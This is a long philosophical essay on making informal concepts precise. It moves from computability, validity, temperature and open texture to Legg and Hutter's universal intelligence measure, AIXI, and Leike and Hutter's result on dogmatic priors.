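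In a 1946 lecture, Gödel said that Turing's work had given "an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning that the definition of computability does not depend on the choice of formalism. He contrasted this with provability, which depends on the system. For example, mathematicians can prove Goodstein's theorem, a statement about sequences of whole numbers, in standard set theory but not from the usual axioms of arithmetic. But a function that a clerk can calculate in one reasonable system is calculable in all of them.

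The definitions of "computable" that agreed were all definitions of what a human being can do by rote. People sometimes conclude from their agreement that nothing in the universe could calculate more than a Turing machine can, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fallacy. Whether a machine could do more is a separate question, and partly one for physicists. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, noted that a machine could if Newton's physics were true and signals could travel at any speed. So mathematicians made one meaning of "computable" precise by deciding fairly early which meaning they wanted.

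### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Carnap did not think anyone could prove that an exact concept matches an informal one, but Kreisel thought this was sometimes possible. In the 1960s he developed a method he called "informal rigour", which he compared to philosophical proof. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) describes how he first looked for obvious principles about an informal concept, then combined them with a mathematical theorem to settle a question the principles had left open. His best-known example is now called the squeezing argument.

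Height illustrates the idea. Any man over seven feet is tall, and any tall man is over five feet, so the vague group of tall men lies between two exact groups. This tells us little about who is tall, because most men are between five and seven feet. But if every man over five feet were also over seven feet, the two exact groups would contain the same men, and so would the group of tall men, even though nobody had drawn a sharp line around it.

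Kreisel applied this to logical validity. Informally, an argument in first-order logic is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its words refer to, apart from logical words such as "all" and "not". For example, the argument "some nurses are poets, some poets are Swedes, so some nurses are Swedes" is invalid. If we replace nurses with even numbers, poets with multiples of 3, and Swedes with odd numbers, the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Some even numbers are multiples of 3, and some multiples of 3 are odd, but no even numbers are odd.

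This idea of validity is still vague because it doesn't specify what the words can refer to. The usual textbook definition covers every set of objects. But mathematicians also talk about collections too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. An argument might in principle work for every set but fail for one of these larger collections, and the textbook definition would then wrongly count it as valid.

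To rule this out, we need a sufficient condition for validity and a necessary one. The sufficient condition is that we can derive the argument's conclusion from its premises by the standard rules of first-order logic. Each rule, such as the one that lets us infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold", preserves truth whatever the words refer to, so a chain of these steps does too. The necessary condition is that the argument has no counterexample in the whole numbers like the one about nurses. A valid argument can't have one, because its words can refer to numbers.

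Gödel's completeness theorem, from 1929, closes the gap. It implies that if an argument has no counterexample in the whole numbers, then we can derive its conclusion by the rules. So every derivable argument is valid, every valid argument lacks a numerical counterexample, and every argument that lacks one is derivable. All three groups must therefore contain exactly the same arguments. Worries about enormous collections turn out not to matter, because an argument that fails for one of them also fails for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. (Smith's version uses the whole numbers, while Kreisel's own used every set, with the same result.)

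It is unclear how much this proves about validity in the everyday sense. The philosopher Hartry Field took the argument to be about our intuitive notion of validity, but Smith thinks we have no single intuitive notion. For example, the argument "the Moon is made of cheese and is not made of cheese, so Paris is in Peru" is valid by the definition above because its premise can never be true, but many people would say that the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is not valid by the same definition, because "water" and "H₂O" are not logical words and could refer to other things, yet the premise arguably can't be true without the conclusion. Smith concludes that people must first choose one way to tidy up their ideas about validity, and that Kreisel's argument applies only to the tidied-up notion.

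Smith seems to be right. Dean and Kurokawa find that Kreisel was interested in validity as mathematicians used it, and said little about everyday speech. They also quote the logician Stephen Read, who observed that followers of rival logics can run similar arguments with their own rules, as long as they have a suitable completeness theorem. A squeezing argument can therefore show that each of several refined notions is exact, but it can't be used to choose between them. It also can't be completed without such a theorem, and second-order logic, which allows generalisations about properties as well as objects, doesn't have one on the standard interpretation, because no set of mechanically checkable rules captures all the valid arguments.

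Someone could try to squeeze intelligence in the same way. A being that outdid every human at every intellectual task would surely be intelligent, and anything intelligent must surely be able to solve some problems. But crows, chess programs and humans all meet the second condition without meeting the first, and it is hard to imagine a theorem that would prove the two conditions equivalent.

### Probability and fitness

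Probability is a partial success at making an everyday concept precise. Mathematicians have agreed on its basic rules since Andrei Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933. The probability of an event is never below zero, the probability of something certain is 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The last rule also has a version for infinite lists of events. Together with a few assumptions about dice, these rules imply that the chance of rolling two sixes is 1/36.

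The axioms of probability do not determine what the numbers measure. If a farmer divides a field into plots, the plots' shares of the area satisfy the axioms even though they are not probabilities. No share is negative, the whole field counts as 1, and the shares of separate plots add up.

Carnap argued that the word "probability" covers two concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. Suppose you know that a coin is heavily biased but not which way. Your evidence supports heads and tails equally, so it seems reasonable to give heads a probability of 1/2. But the long-run frequency of heads is not 1/2, because the coin is biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that frequencies are partly a matter of observation, whereas Carnap thought that claims about evidential support were true or false by the rules of a chosen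 language. Other philosophers take probabilities to be personal degrees of belief, or physical tendencies. People who disagree about what probability is can use the same equations, so agreement on the mathematics doesn't show that they share one concept.

The difficulty with fitness is choosing the right formula. In the debate about realism, Kosoy defined fitness as the expected number of descendants. Imagine two types of plant that live for one year and reproduce without mating. Type A always leaves 2 offspring. Type B leaves 1 in a bad year and an average of 3.2 in a good year, and the two are equally common. B averages (1 + 3.2)/2 = 2.1 offspring, so if fitness is just expected offspring, B is fitter than A.

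But A outgrows B in the long run, because populations grow by multiplication. Over one bad year and one good year, B's numbers grow by a factor of 1 × 3.2 = 3.2, and A's by 2 × 2 = 4. B's long-run growth factor per generation is the square root of 3.2, or about 1.79, compared with 2 for A.

Counting more distant descendants doesn't fix the definition. After 20 years, one A plant has 2²⁰ descendants, or about 1.05 million. The expected number for B is 2.1²⁰, or about 2.8 million, but most of this comes from rare runs of good years, when B has enormous numbers of descendants. If 10 of the 20 years are good, B has only about 113,000. It needs at least 12 good years to overtake A, which has about a one in four chance of happening. Over 200 years it needs at least 120 good ones, and the chance falls to about 3 in 1,000. So B has more expected descendants over any period, but over a long one it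 almost always ends up with fewer than A.

The result also depends on whether the plants all have good or bad years together. Suppose instead that the weather is always the same, and that each B seed has an even chance of landing in good or bad soil. Each B plant has the same chances of leaving 1 or 3.2 offspring as before, but in a large population about half the B plants now do well every year. The population therefore grows by a factor of about 2.1 each year, and B wins. Defining fitness as expected offspring works in this case, but it is false as a general definition.

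A better measure is a type's long-run growth rate, which for B is 1.79 when the plants share their luck and about 2.1 when they don't. It is just as exact, and it gives the right winner in both cases. But it describes a type of plant in a particular pattern of conditions, and can't be calculated from one plant's prospects alone. It also ignores the chance that a small population dies out first. Biologists can calculate these quantities precisely, as Kosoy said, but they have to know which question they are answering.

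### Three marks of success

The successful definitions share three features that we can look for in definitions of intelligence and rationality. The first is that independent definitions converge. If several researchers defined intelligence in different ways and their definitions all ranked a crow, a chess program and a ten-year-old in the same order, that would be some evidence that they had found a single thing. The evidence would be weaker if the researchers had all started with the same examples or copied one another's assumptions.

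Definitions that agree on familiar cases can also disagree on unfamiliar ones. Antos (2024), in *Defectiveness of formal concepts*, gives an example from arithmetic. We can define a prime as a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly, or as one that, whenever it divides a product, divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. The definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers. But mathematicians also study numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Here 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The only divisors of 2 are still ±1 and ±2, so it is prime by the first definition. But it divides 6 without dividing either 1 + √−5 or 1 − √−5, so it isn't prime by the second. Someone who worked only with ordinary whole numbers would have had no reason to choose between the definitions. Two definitions of rationality could likewise agree about people but disagree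 about very different minds.

Another sign that a definition is right is that small changes to the formalism don't change its results. Adding a tape to a Turing machine doesn't change what it can compute, but in the example of the plants, switching from one kind of average to another reverses the conclusion. When a definition of intelligence includes a choice that nobody can justify, such as how to weight several tests, it is worth varying that choice to see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the ranking partly reflects the choice.

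The remaining mark is agreement with clear cases. Turing gave evidence of this by showing that his machines can compute large classes of numbers that mathematicians would naturally call computable, including π. A definition may overrule a clear case, as the zoologists' definition did with whales, but it should have some advantage that makes up for it. For example, a definition of rationality that made it irrational to check the forecast before a long hike would need to be very fruitful to justify that result.

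## What goes wrong when a concept is applied far outside the cases that taught it?

Two definitions of a prime number can agree about every ordinary whole number and disagree about less familiar kinds of number. The same can happen with definitions of everyday concepts. Children learn words like "strong", "alive" and "clever" from people, animals and things around the house, and as adults they apply them to viruses, companies and software. Extrapolating a concept means applying it to cases far from the ones where people learned and tested it. This often works. People who learned "hot" from soup and stoves can ask how hot the surface of the Sun is, and the question has an answer, about 5,500°C. But extrapolation can also fail, and the remedy depends on what went wrong.

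### Traits that come apart

Some words cover several traits that usually go together. "Strong" covers a firm grip, powerful arms and much else. A furniture mover is stronger than his eight-year-old daughter in all these ways, so nobody needs to ask which one "stronger" refers to. But the man with the strongest arms in the world probably doesn't have the strongest grip. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why this pattern is so common. For example, professional basketball players are mostly very tall, but thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional don't play in the league.

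Suppose we measure a million people on two traits. Scores on each trait follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and we count them in standard deviations from the average, so about two people in three score between −1 and 1. The correlation between the traits is 0.9, which is very high on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If the traits are jointly normal, people who score *x* on one trait average 0.9*x* on the other, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The highest of a million scores is typically about 4.9, so we should expect the leader on one trait to score about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4 on the other, give or take 0.44. That score is very high, but five or six people in a million would beat it.

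In ordinary comparisons, the same two traits hardly ever rank people differently. Someone who is 2 standard deviations ahead of another person on the first trait has a 99.8% chance of also being ahead on the second. But in a group of a million, the leader on the first trait is usually only about 0.2 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, and has about a 61% chance of also being ahead on the second. Someone who learned "strong" from obvious cases would have seen almost no conflicts between arm strength and grip strength, so they would have had no reason to decide which mattered more.

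Lewis's explanation is that other things also affect the result. He imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. The few people who score 4 in intelligence will mostly be about average in conscientiousness, so their total is about 4. For every ten of them, several hundred people score 3 in intelligence, and about ten of those will score at least 2 in conscientiousness, for a total of 5 or more. The richest people are therefore clever but not the cleverest, even though extra intelligence never does any harm in this model. (Lewis's own numerical example uses the square of the correlation where the arithmetic needs the correlation itself, but his argument doesn't depend on this.)

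Despite all this, "strong" is still a fairly useful concept. The arm-wrestling champion is still an excellent bet in a gripping contest, just as Lewis would still bet on a man of 6′11″ over one of 6′4″ at basketball. Only the question of who is strongest lacks a clear answer, and people can settle it by choosing a contest.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) applies the argument to happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. But everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that we learn the word from easy cases like these, which fit several definitions equally well. Two people could use "happy" in slightly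 different senses for years and not notice until they compared Finland with Costa Rica.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* replies that meaning and positive emotion conflict everywhere, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. This seems too strong as a general claim, since severe depression tends to take away both, though it may hold for someone choosing between a comfortable job and a demanding one. If the conflict were everywhere, "happy" would also be hard to apply in everyday comparisons, and extrapolation would not be the cause of the difficulty.

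More seriously, the arithmetic assumes that the correlation stays the same. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through several stations and then run to opposite ends of the map. After the split, something that does brilliantly by one measure may do terribly by another. For example, children who are quick at long division are probably better than average at following a story, but a pocket calculator divides faster than any child and can't follow a story at all. The correlation came from something about children, perhaps that they use the same memory and attention for both tasks, so there was no reason to expect it in calculators.

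### Cases that past use leaves undecided

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say if an apparent cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. According to *Why Open Texture?* (Imocrante and Zanetti, 2020), we could say either that some cats grow enormous or that this animal was never a cat. Waismann thought that our past use of "cat" did not settle the matter, and he said that such words have "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines open texture as the possibility of a case in which neither the established use of a word nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies.

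J. L. Austin, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a similar example a year later. In it, we make sure a bird is a real goldfinch, and then it explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thought we wouldn't know what to say, not that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*, he held that classifying anything new is partly a decision, because someone has to judge whether it is similar enough to the standard examples, and the answer can depend on the purpose. "France is hexagonal" may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer.

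Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but a basketball coach can make it exact by counting any man of at least 1.835 metres as tall. Nobody can remove open texture this way, because nobody can foresee every new case. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the baby, so people had no need to say which of these made her the mother. Then doctors learned to transfer embryos, and one woman could carry a baby that came from another woman's egg.

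An undecided case is different from an unknown one, though the two are easily confused. If I hear scratching inside a locked box, I may be unable to tell whether it contains a cat, but there is a fact about what is in there. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not separating the two, and his original example does mix them. He asks whether we can ever be certain that the animal next door is a cat, and also what we should call it if it grows, but only the second question is about open texture.

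Many philosophers think that scientific words avoid this problem. On their view, people use "gold" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar metal, so science can settle the strange cases. Waismann asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Gold-198, which doctors have used to treat cancer, is close to his example. It is radioactive, but chemists call it gold because its atoms have 79 protons, the same number as in ordinary gold.

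That example supports the philosophers, but scientists still had to make a choice to settle it. Early in the twentieth century, chemists found atoms that differed in weight but behaved almost identically in reactions, and had to decide whether these were different elements. They chose to classify atoms by the charge of the nucleus, which predicts chemical behaviour much better than weight does. Shapiro and Roberts add that people also classify things for non-scientific purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken.

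Past cases also leave room for more than one prediction, which is the source of Nelson Goodman's riddle about learning from evidence.

### Presuppositions that fail

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone explaining that "it is five o'clock on the Sun" means that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here. This explanation doesn't help, because telling the time of day originally depended on where the Sun was in the sky, and nobody standing on the Sun could see it rise or set. But engineers who drive rovers on Mars can use local Martian time, because Mars turns and has a noon.

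Asking whether it is five o'clock on the Sun is a mistake because the question presupposes something false, not because the case is new or we lack information about it. We could still agree on a use for the words. Astronauts on the International Space Station do this when they keep Greenwich time, but they haven't discovered what time it really is in orbit.

Albert Einstein discovered a much less obvious failure in 1905. People had always assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein began from the principle that light has the same speed for everyone who moves steadily. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving train carriage. For a passenger, the light has equally far to go in each direction, so it reaches both ends at once. For someone on the platform, the back wall is moving towards the flash and the front wall away from it, so the light reaches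 the back first. Both are measuring correctly. If *d* is the distance between two events that are simultaneous for one observer, then for another who moves along the line between them at speed *v*, they are separated by a time of

(*vd*/*c*²)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light.

Suppose that, by our reckoning on Earth, a flare erupts on the Sun, about 500 light-seconds away, exactly as a clock in London strikes five. For an astronaut flying along the line between them at half the speed of light, the two events are nearly five minutes apart, and which comes first depends on her direction. For a passenger in an airliner, they are less than a thousandth of a second apart. People presupposed that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all, and nobody noticed that this was false because it is almost exactly true at the speeds they were used to.

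Physicists still use the word "simultaneous", but they now say that events are simultaneous for a given observer, and they can convert one observer's times into another's. The old question of whether the flare and the chime were simultaneous independently of any observer has no answer. Much of the ordinary concept still applies, though. For example, if the clock struck because a signal from the flare had reached it, all observers would agree that the flare came first.

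"Mother" also relied on a presupposition, as Shapiro and Roberts point out, so failed presuppositions are one cause of open texture. But a court that asks who a child's mother is can usually explain why it needs to know and choose a meaning that serves that purpose, whereas someone who wants to know the absolute time on the Sun, independent of any convention, can't get what they are asking for.

### Principles that start to conflict

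Sometimes two principles of a concept agree in every familiar case but conflict in an unfamiliar one. The best-known example is an imagined case of one person dividing into two, which Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some patients with severe epilepsy have survived surgery that removed or disconnected half the brain. If surgeons could move one half of your brain into a new body and destroy the rest, and the person who woke up remembered your life and had your character, most people would say that you had survived.

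Now suppose that the surgeons transplant both halves into different bodies, and two people wake up, Left and Right. Each has as good a claim to be you as the survivor in the first story. But if both are you, then Left and Right are the same person, which can't be true if Left moves to Paris, Right moves to Rome, and they never meet again. Nobody had ever divided before, so there had never been a conflict between our two principles, that whoever continues your mental life in this way is you and that one person can't be two people.

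Every answer has a problem. If neither survivor is you, then you died because the operation worked twice, though you would have lived if it had worked once. If only one is you, something must distinguish that one from the other, and the case was designed so that nothing visible does. Richard Swinburne, who believes in souls, accepts that one of them may be you even though nobody could find out which. David Lewis suggested that two people had shared your body all along, which avoids the contradiction but means that anyone counting people before the operation would have counted one where there were two. Parfit thought that once we knew what had happened to the brain, the memories and the character, there was nothing further to discover. He concluded that identity matters less than people suppose, because each survivor would have what we care about in ordinary survival.

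Parfit's conclusion seems the most plausible of these, though it requires that there are no souls of Swinburne's type. It also leaves practical questions open, such as who must repay £10,000 that you owed a bank before the operation. A legislature could make Left and Right each pay half, but it would be deciding, not finding out, who had borrowed the money. Some philosophers see a similar conflict in Newcomb's problem, where two appealing principles of choice recommend different actions.

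### How scientists extended temperature

Despite these failures, a concept can sometimes be trusted far outside the cases that taught it, as the history of temperature shows. Hasok Chang tells much of that history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer works only while the mercury is liquid. In the winter of 1759–60, Joseph Adam Braun froze mercury in St Petersburg with a mixture of snow and acid, and his thermometer fell to hundreds of degrees below zero Fahrenheit. The reading was wrong because mercury shrinks sharply as it freezes. More careful experiments at Hudson's Bay two decades later put mercury's freezing point at about −39°F.

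At the other extreme, mercury boils at about 675°F, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. In 1782 Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, described a way to measure higher temperatures. He put small pieces of clay in the kiln, let them cool, and measured how much they had shrunk by sliding them along a narrowing groove. The hotter the kiln had been, the further a piece slid. This gave potters a useful scale, but it didn't show how Wedgwood's degrees compared with Fahrenheit's.

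Wedgwood tried to connect the scales using the expansion of a piece of silver. He concluded that each of his degrees equalled 130°F and that silver melted at about 4,700°F. The modern figure is about 1,760°F. Other investigators used methods such as measuring the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air, and the amount of ice a hot piece of metal could melt. Their results didn't match perfectly, but they were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's.

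None of these investigators could check a method against the true temperature, because they had no established thermometer for that range. Chang argues that the methods supported one another instead. He thinks a good extension of a measurement should agree with the old method where both work, and should respect whatever meaning the concept already has in the new range. For example, people already knew that a fire hot enough to melt iron is hotter than one that can only melt lead, so a pyrometer that reversed that order would have been a bad one.

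Percy Bridgman, an American physicist who won a Nobel Prize for work on extremely high pressures, often worked beyond the range of existing gauges. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. Measuring a field with a rod and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so strictly they define two concepts of length. Using one name for both is convenient as long as the results agree where the methods overlap, but he thought people who did so could easily forget they were taking a risk.

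Taken literally, Bridgman's view implies that Wedgwood wasn't wrong about silver, because he was measuring clay-shrinkage temperature while others were measuring platinum-expansion temperature. But then it's hard to explain why anyone compared the results. Wedgwood and his critics acted as if they were measuring the same thing, and the agreement among several very different methods gave them some reason to think so. Bridgman was still right about the danger that two methods can agree perfectly over the range where both work and disagree outside it. A third method may be needed to show which is wrong.

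William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, eventually provided a firmer basis for comparing methods by defining temperature without relying on mercury, clay or any other substance. He used the theory of ideal heat engines, which take heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and release the rest into something cold. In the version he settled on, the ratio of the two absolute temperatures equals the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat released. If such an engine takes 500 joules from a furnace and releases 300 joules into a river at 300 kelvin (27°C), the furnace must be at 500 kelvin.

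Nobody can build a perfectly efficient engine of this type, so Kelvin still had to connect his definition to real instruments. He and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and used ordinary thermometers to measure the small changes in temperature. From these changes they estimated how far a real gas thermometer departed from the ideal scale. Chang doesn't regard this procedure as a vicious circle, because they used an imperfect standard to develop a theory and then used the theory to correct the standard.

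Temperatures below zero seem impossible on the Kelvin scale, but in 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound reported producing one in the magnetic nuclei of a crystal. Physicists now define 1/*T* as the rate at which entropy rises with energy, and entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements at a given energy. Ten tiny magnets that can each be in a low-energy or a high-energy state have one arrangement with all ten low, ten with one high, and 252 with five high. The number then falls, to 210 with six high and 1 with all ten high. Once more than half the magnets are in the high state, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, so *T* is negative.

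A system at a negative temperature is hotter than anything at a positive one. If the two touch, heat flows from the negative system to the positive one, because both then gain entropy. This seems strange partly because of how the scale is numbered. As the magnets gain energy, 1/*T* falls smoothly through zero, while *T* climbs to infinity and reappears at minus infinity. The extension keeps what most people would consider essential to "hotter", that heat flows from the hotter thing to the colder, and gives up only the idea that hotter things always get higher numbers. Some physicists, including Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert, prefer another definition of entropy that rules out negative temperatures.

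### Repair, decision and no answer

A better theory can repair a concept when it explains why the familiar cases went together and still gives definite results in the new ones. Kelvin's definition did this for temperature, and mathematicians have done it for some of their own concepts. *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* describes how they proved theorems about polyhedra and area long before they had rigorous definitions, and later sharpened the terms until no open texture seemed to remain. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed that other solids with flat faces also give 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Mathematicians learned more by working out how the total depends on a solid's holes and hollows than they would have by refusing to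 call this one a polyhedron, and once they had done so, the name mattered much less.

Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann contrasted open empirical concepts with closed mathematical ones. But the hollow cube suggests that mathematical concepts may become closed only after a lot of work.

Theory is less help when traits that usually occur together no longer do, and each is real and matters to people. A physiologist might discover why grip and arm strength usually go together without discovering which one makes a person truly strong. Somebody has to decide how to use the word. Shapiro and Roberts say people can extend or withhold the word by agreement, let it take on several senses, or invent new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". The decision need not be arbitrary. A doctor tracing an inherited disease needs to find the woman who produced the egg, while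 a midwife needs the one who is pregnant.

Some questions have no answer even after everyone has agreed on the facts and the words. A question is usually of this kind if we can answer every more specific question and still don't know what would count as an answer to the original. We can say when the flare and the chime happened for the astronaut and for the people in London, and there is no further fact about their absolute order. The case of Left and Right is less certain, because someone who believes in souls thinks there is a further fact. So a claim that a question has no answer depends on a theory of what there is to know, and that theory may be wrong. A potter in 1750 who said it was meaningless to ask how many degrees Fahrenheit a kiln reached would have been wrong, although no thermometer of his time could have measured it.

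Questions about intelligence and rationality may need any of these treatments. If a crow is better than a dog at using tools but worse at reading human gestures, we may have to choose a purpose before we can say which is more intelligent. But if a theory explained why tool use and social skill go together in so many animals, it might reveal a quantity that either the crow or the dog has more of. Ngo suspects that the phrase "perfect rationality" presupposes a single end point for improvement. If there isn't one, research can't tell us what a perfectly rational being would do.

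## Can intelligence be defined as success across all computable environments?

We could try to count every task there is, instead of choosing between the crow's skill with tools and the dog's skill with people. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and summarized what they had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

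### Building the measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward lets us give an agent a goal without explaining it in words, as a trainer does with dog treats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice and change the guess. The player's inner workings don't affect the score, so a person, a program and a huge table of prepared answers get the same score if they make the same guesses.

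We measure an agent's success in one environment by adding up the rewards it can expect, but which agent does better can depend on how many turns we count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another averages 0.2 over 80 turns of exploring and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the second is ahead by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time limit, so they allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards.

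Legg and Hutter counted every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance, such as the coin game. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for using this principle. The expected answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, ?" is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and then 58.

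Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen universal Turing machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the score of an agent *A* is

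Σ 2^(−*K*(*E*)) × *V*(*A*, *E*),

where *K*(*E*) is the complexity of environment *E*, *V*(*A*, *E*) is the total reward that *A* can expect there, and Σ means adding up over all the environments. No program on the chosen machine is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1.

The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher than Deep Blue. A program that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still, since it will give up a small reward now to get one sixteen times as large on the next turn. Legg and Hutter thought it possible that people would not score much higher than some learning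 algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

The scores also depend on the machine used to measure complexity. Suppose agent A earns the full reward of 1 in an environment whose shortest program has 3 bits, and nothing anywhere else. Agent B earns 1 only in an environment whose shortest program has 5 bits. A scores 2⁻³ = 1/8 and B scores 2⁻⁵ = 1/32, so A ranks as more intelligent. But choosing a machine is like choosing a programming language, and another language could give the first environment a 5-bit program and the second a 3-bit one. B would then score 1/8 and A 1/32, although neither agent had changed. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines.

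### The agent with the top score

Hutter had already defined the agent with the highest possible score. This is AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser that Ngo dismissed as brute force. It starts by weighting each computable environment as the formula does, then rules out or downgrades those that fit its observations badly.

Imagine that AIXI faces two buttons and only two environments are possible. In one, which has a 3-bit program, the left button gives a reward. In the other, which has a 5-bit program, the right button does. AIXI gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so it considers the first four times as likely and presses the left button. If it gets no reward, it presses the right one from then on.

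AIXI has the highest average score, but it doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or No?" You soon learn that you keep the note if you say yes. But if you say yes to the thirteenth, he shoots you. AIXI would presumably say yes, while a less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude, reasonably, that intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed given what you know.

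AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure. An agent's score is its expected reward under a particular set of weights, and Hutter designed AIXI to maximise expected reward under those weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, whereas the definitions of computability were developed independently of each other.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a practical test. They also deliberately leave efficiency out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

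### No free lunch

Some critics thought that no agent could be intelligent in general because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two search methods that never test the same point twice perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

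For example, suppose you have seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and must guess whether the next is 1 or 0. If the sequences 1111 and 1110 are equally likely, you will be right half the time whatever you guess. The same is true after any other three digits, so someone who looks for patterns does no better than someone who ignores them.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't count all environments equally. If 1111 has a 3-bit program and 1110 has a 5-bit one, the first gets four times the weight, and guessing 1 for the last digit is right four times out of five. This answers the theorem only by assuming that simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for adopting the definition. Giving simple environments more weight seems reasonable for agents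 in a world as regular as ours, but which environments are simple depends on the machine that runs the programs.

### How much depends on the machine

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine matters far more than Hutter and Legg had expected. They describe their results as "entirely negative". They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and an agent can earn at most 1 in any environment.

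Leike and Hutter's main device is the "dogmatic prior". A prior is a set of starting weights on possible environments, and this one deters AIXI from departing from a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that we choose in advance. Suppose AIXI is in front of a row of slot machines, and our policy is always to play the leftmost. We construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as AIXI plays the leftmost machine, but never gives it any reward again once it plays another. They call this punishment "hell". We give the new environment about 99% of the weight and share the other 1% among all the usual ones.

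AIXI now assigns about a 99% probability to hell if it plays any other slot machine. Since the most it can earn is 1, it values trying another machine at less than 0.01. If it expects an average of 0.05 from the leftmost machine, it will keep playing that one, even if the next machine pays 0.9. Experience won't correct the mistake, because an obedient agent sees the same things whether or not the threat is real. Yet these weights meet the formal requirements, because they give every computable environment some weight and there is a universal Turing machine that produces them.

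The same device can give almost any behaviour a high score. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, we can choose a machine that makes AIXI dogmatic about it, so that AIXI follows the policy for as many turns as we like. The turns after that hardly affect the score because later rewards are discounted. The policy therefore scores very close to AIXI, which has the top score on its own machine.

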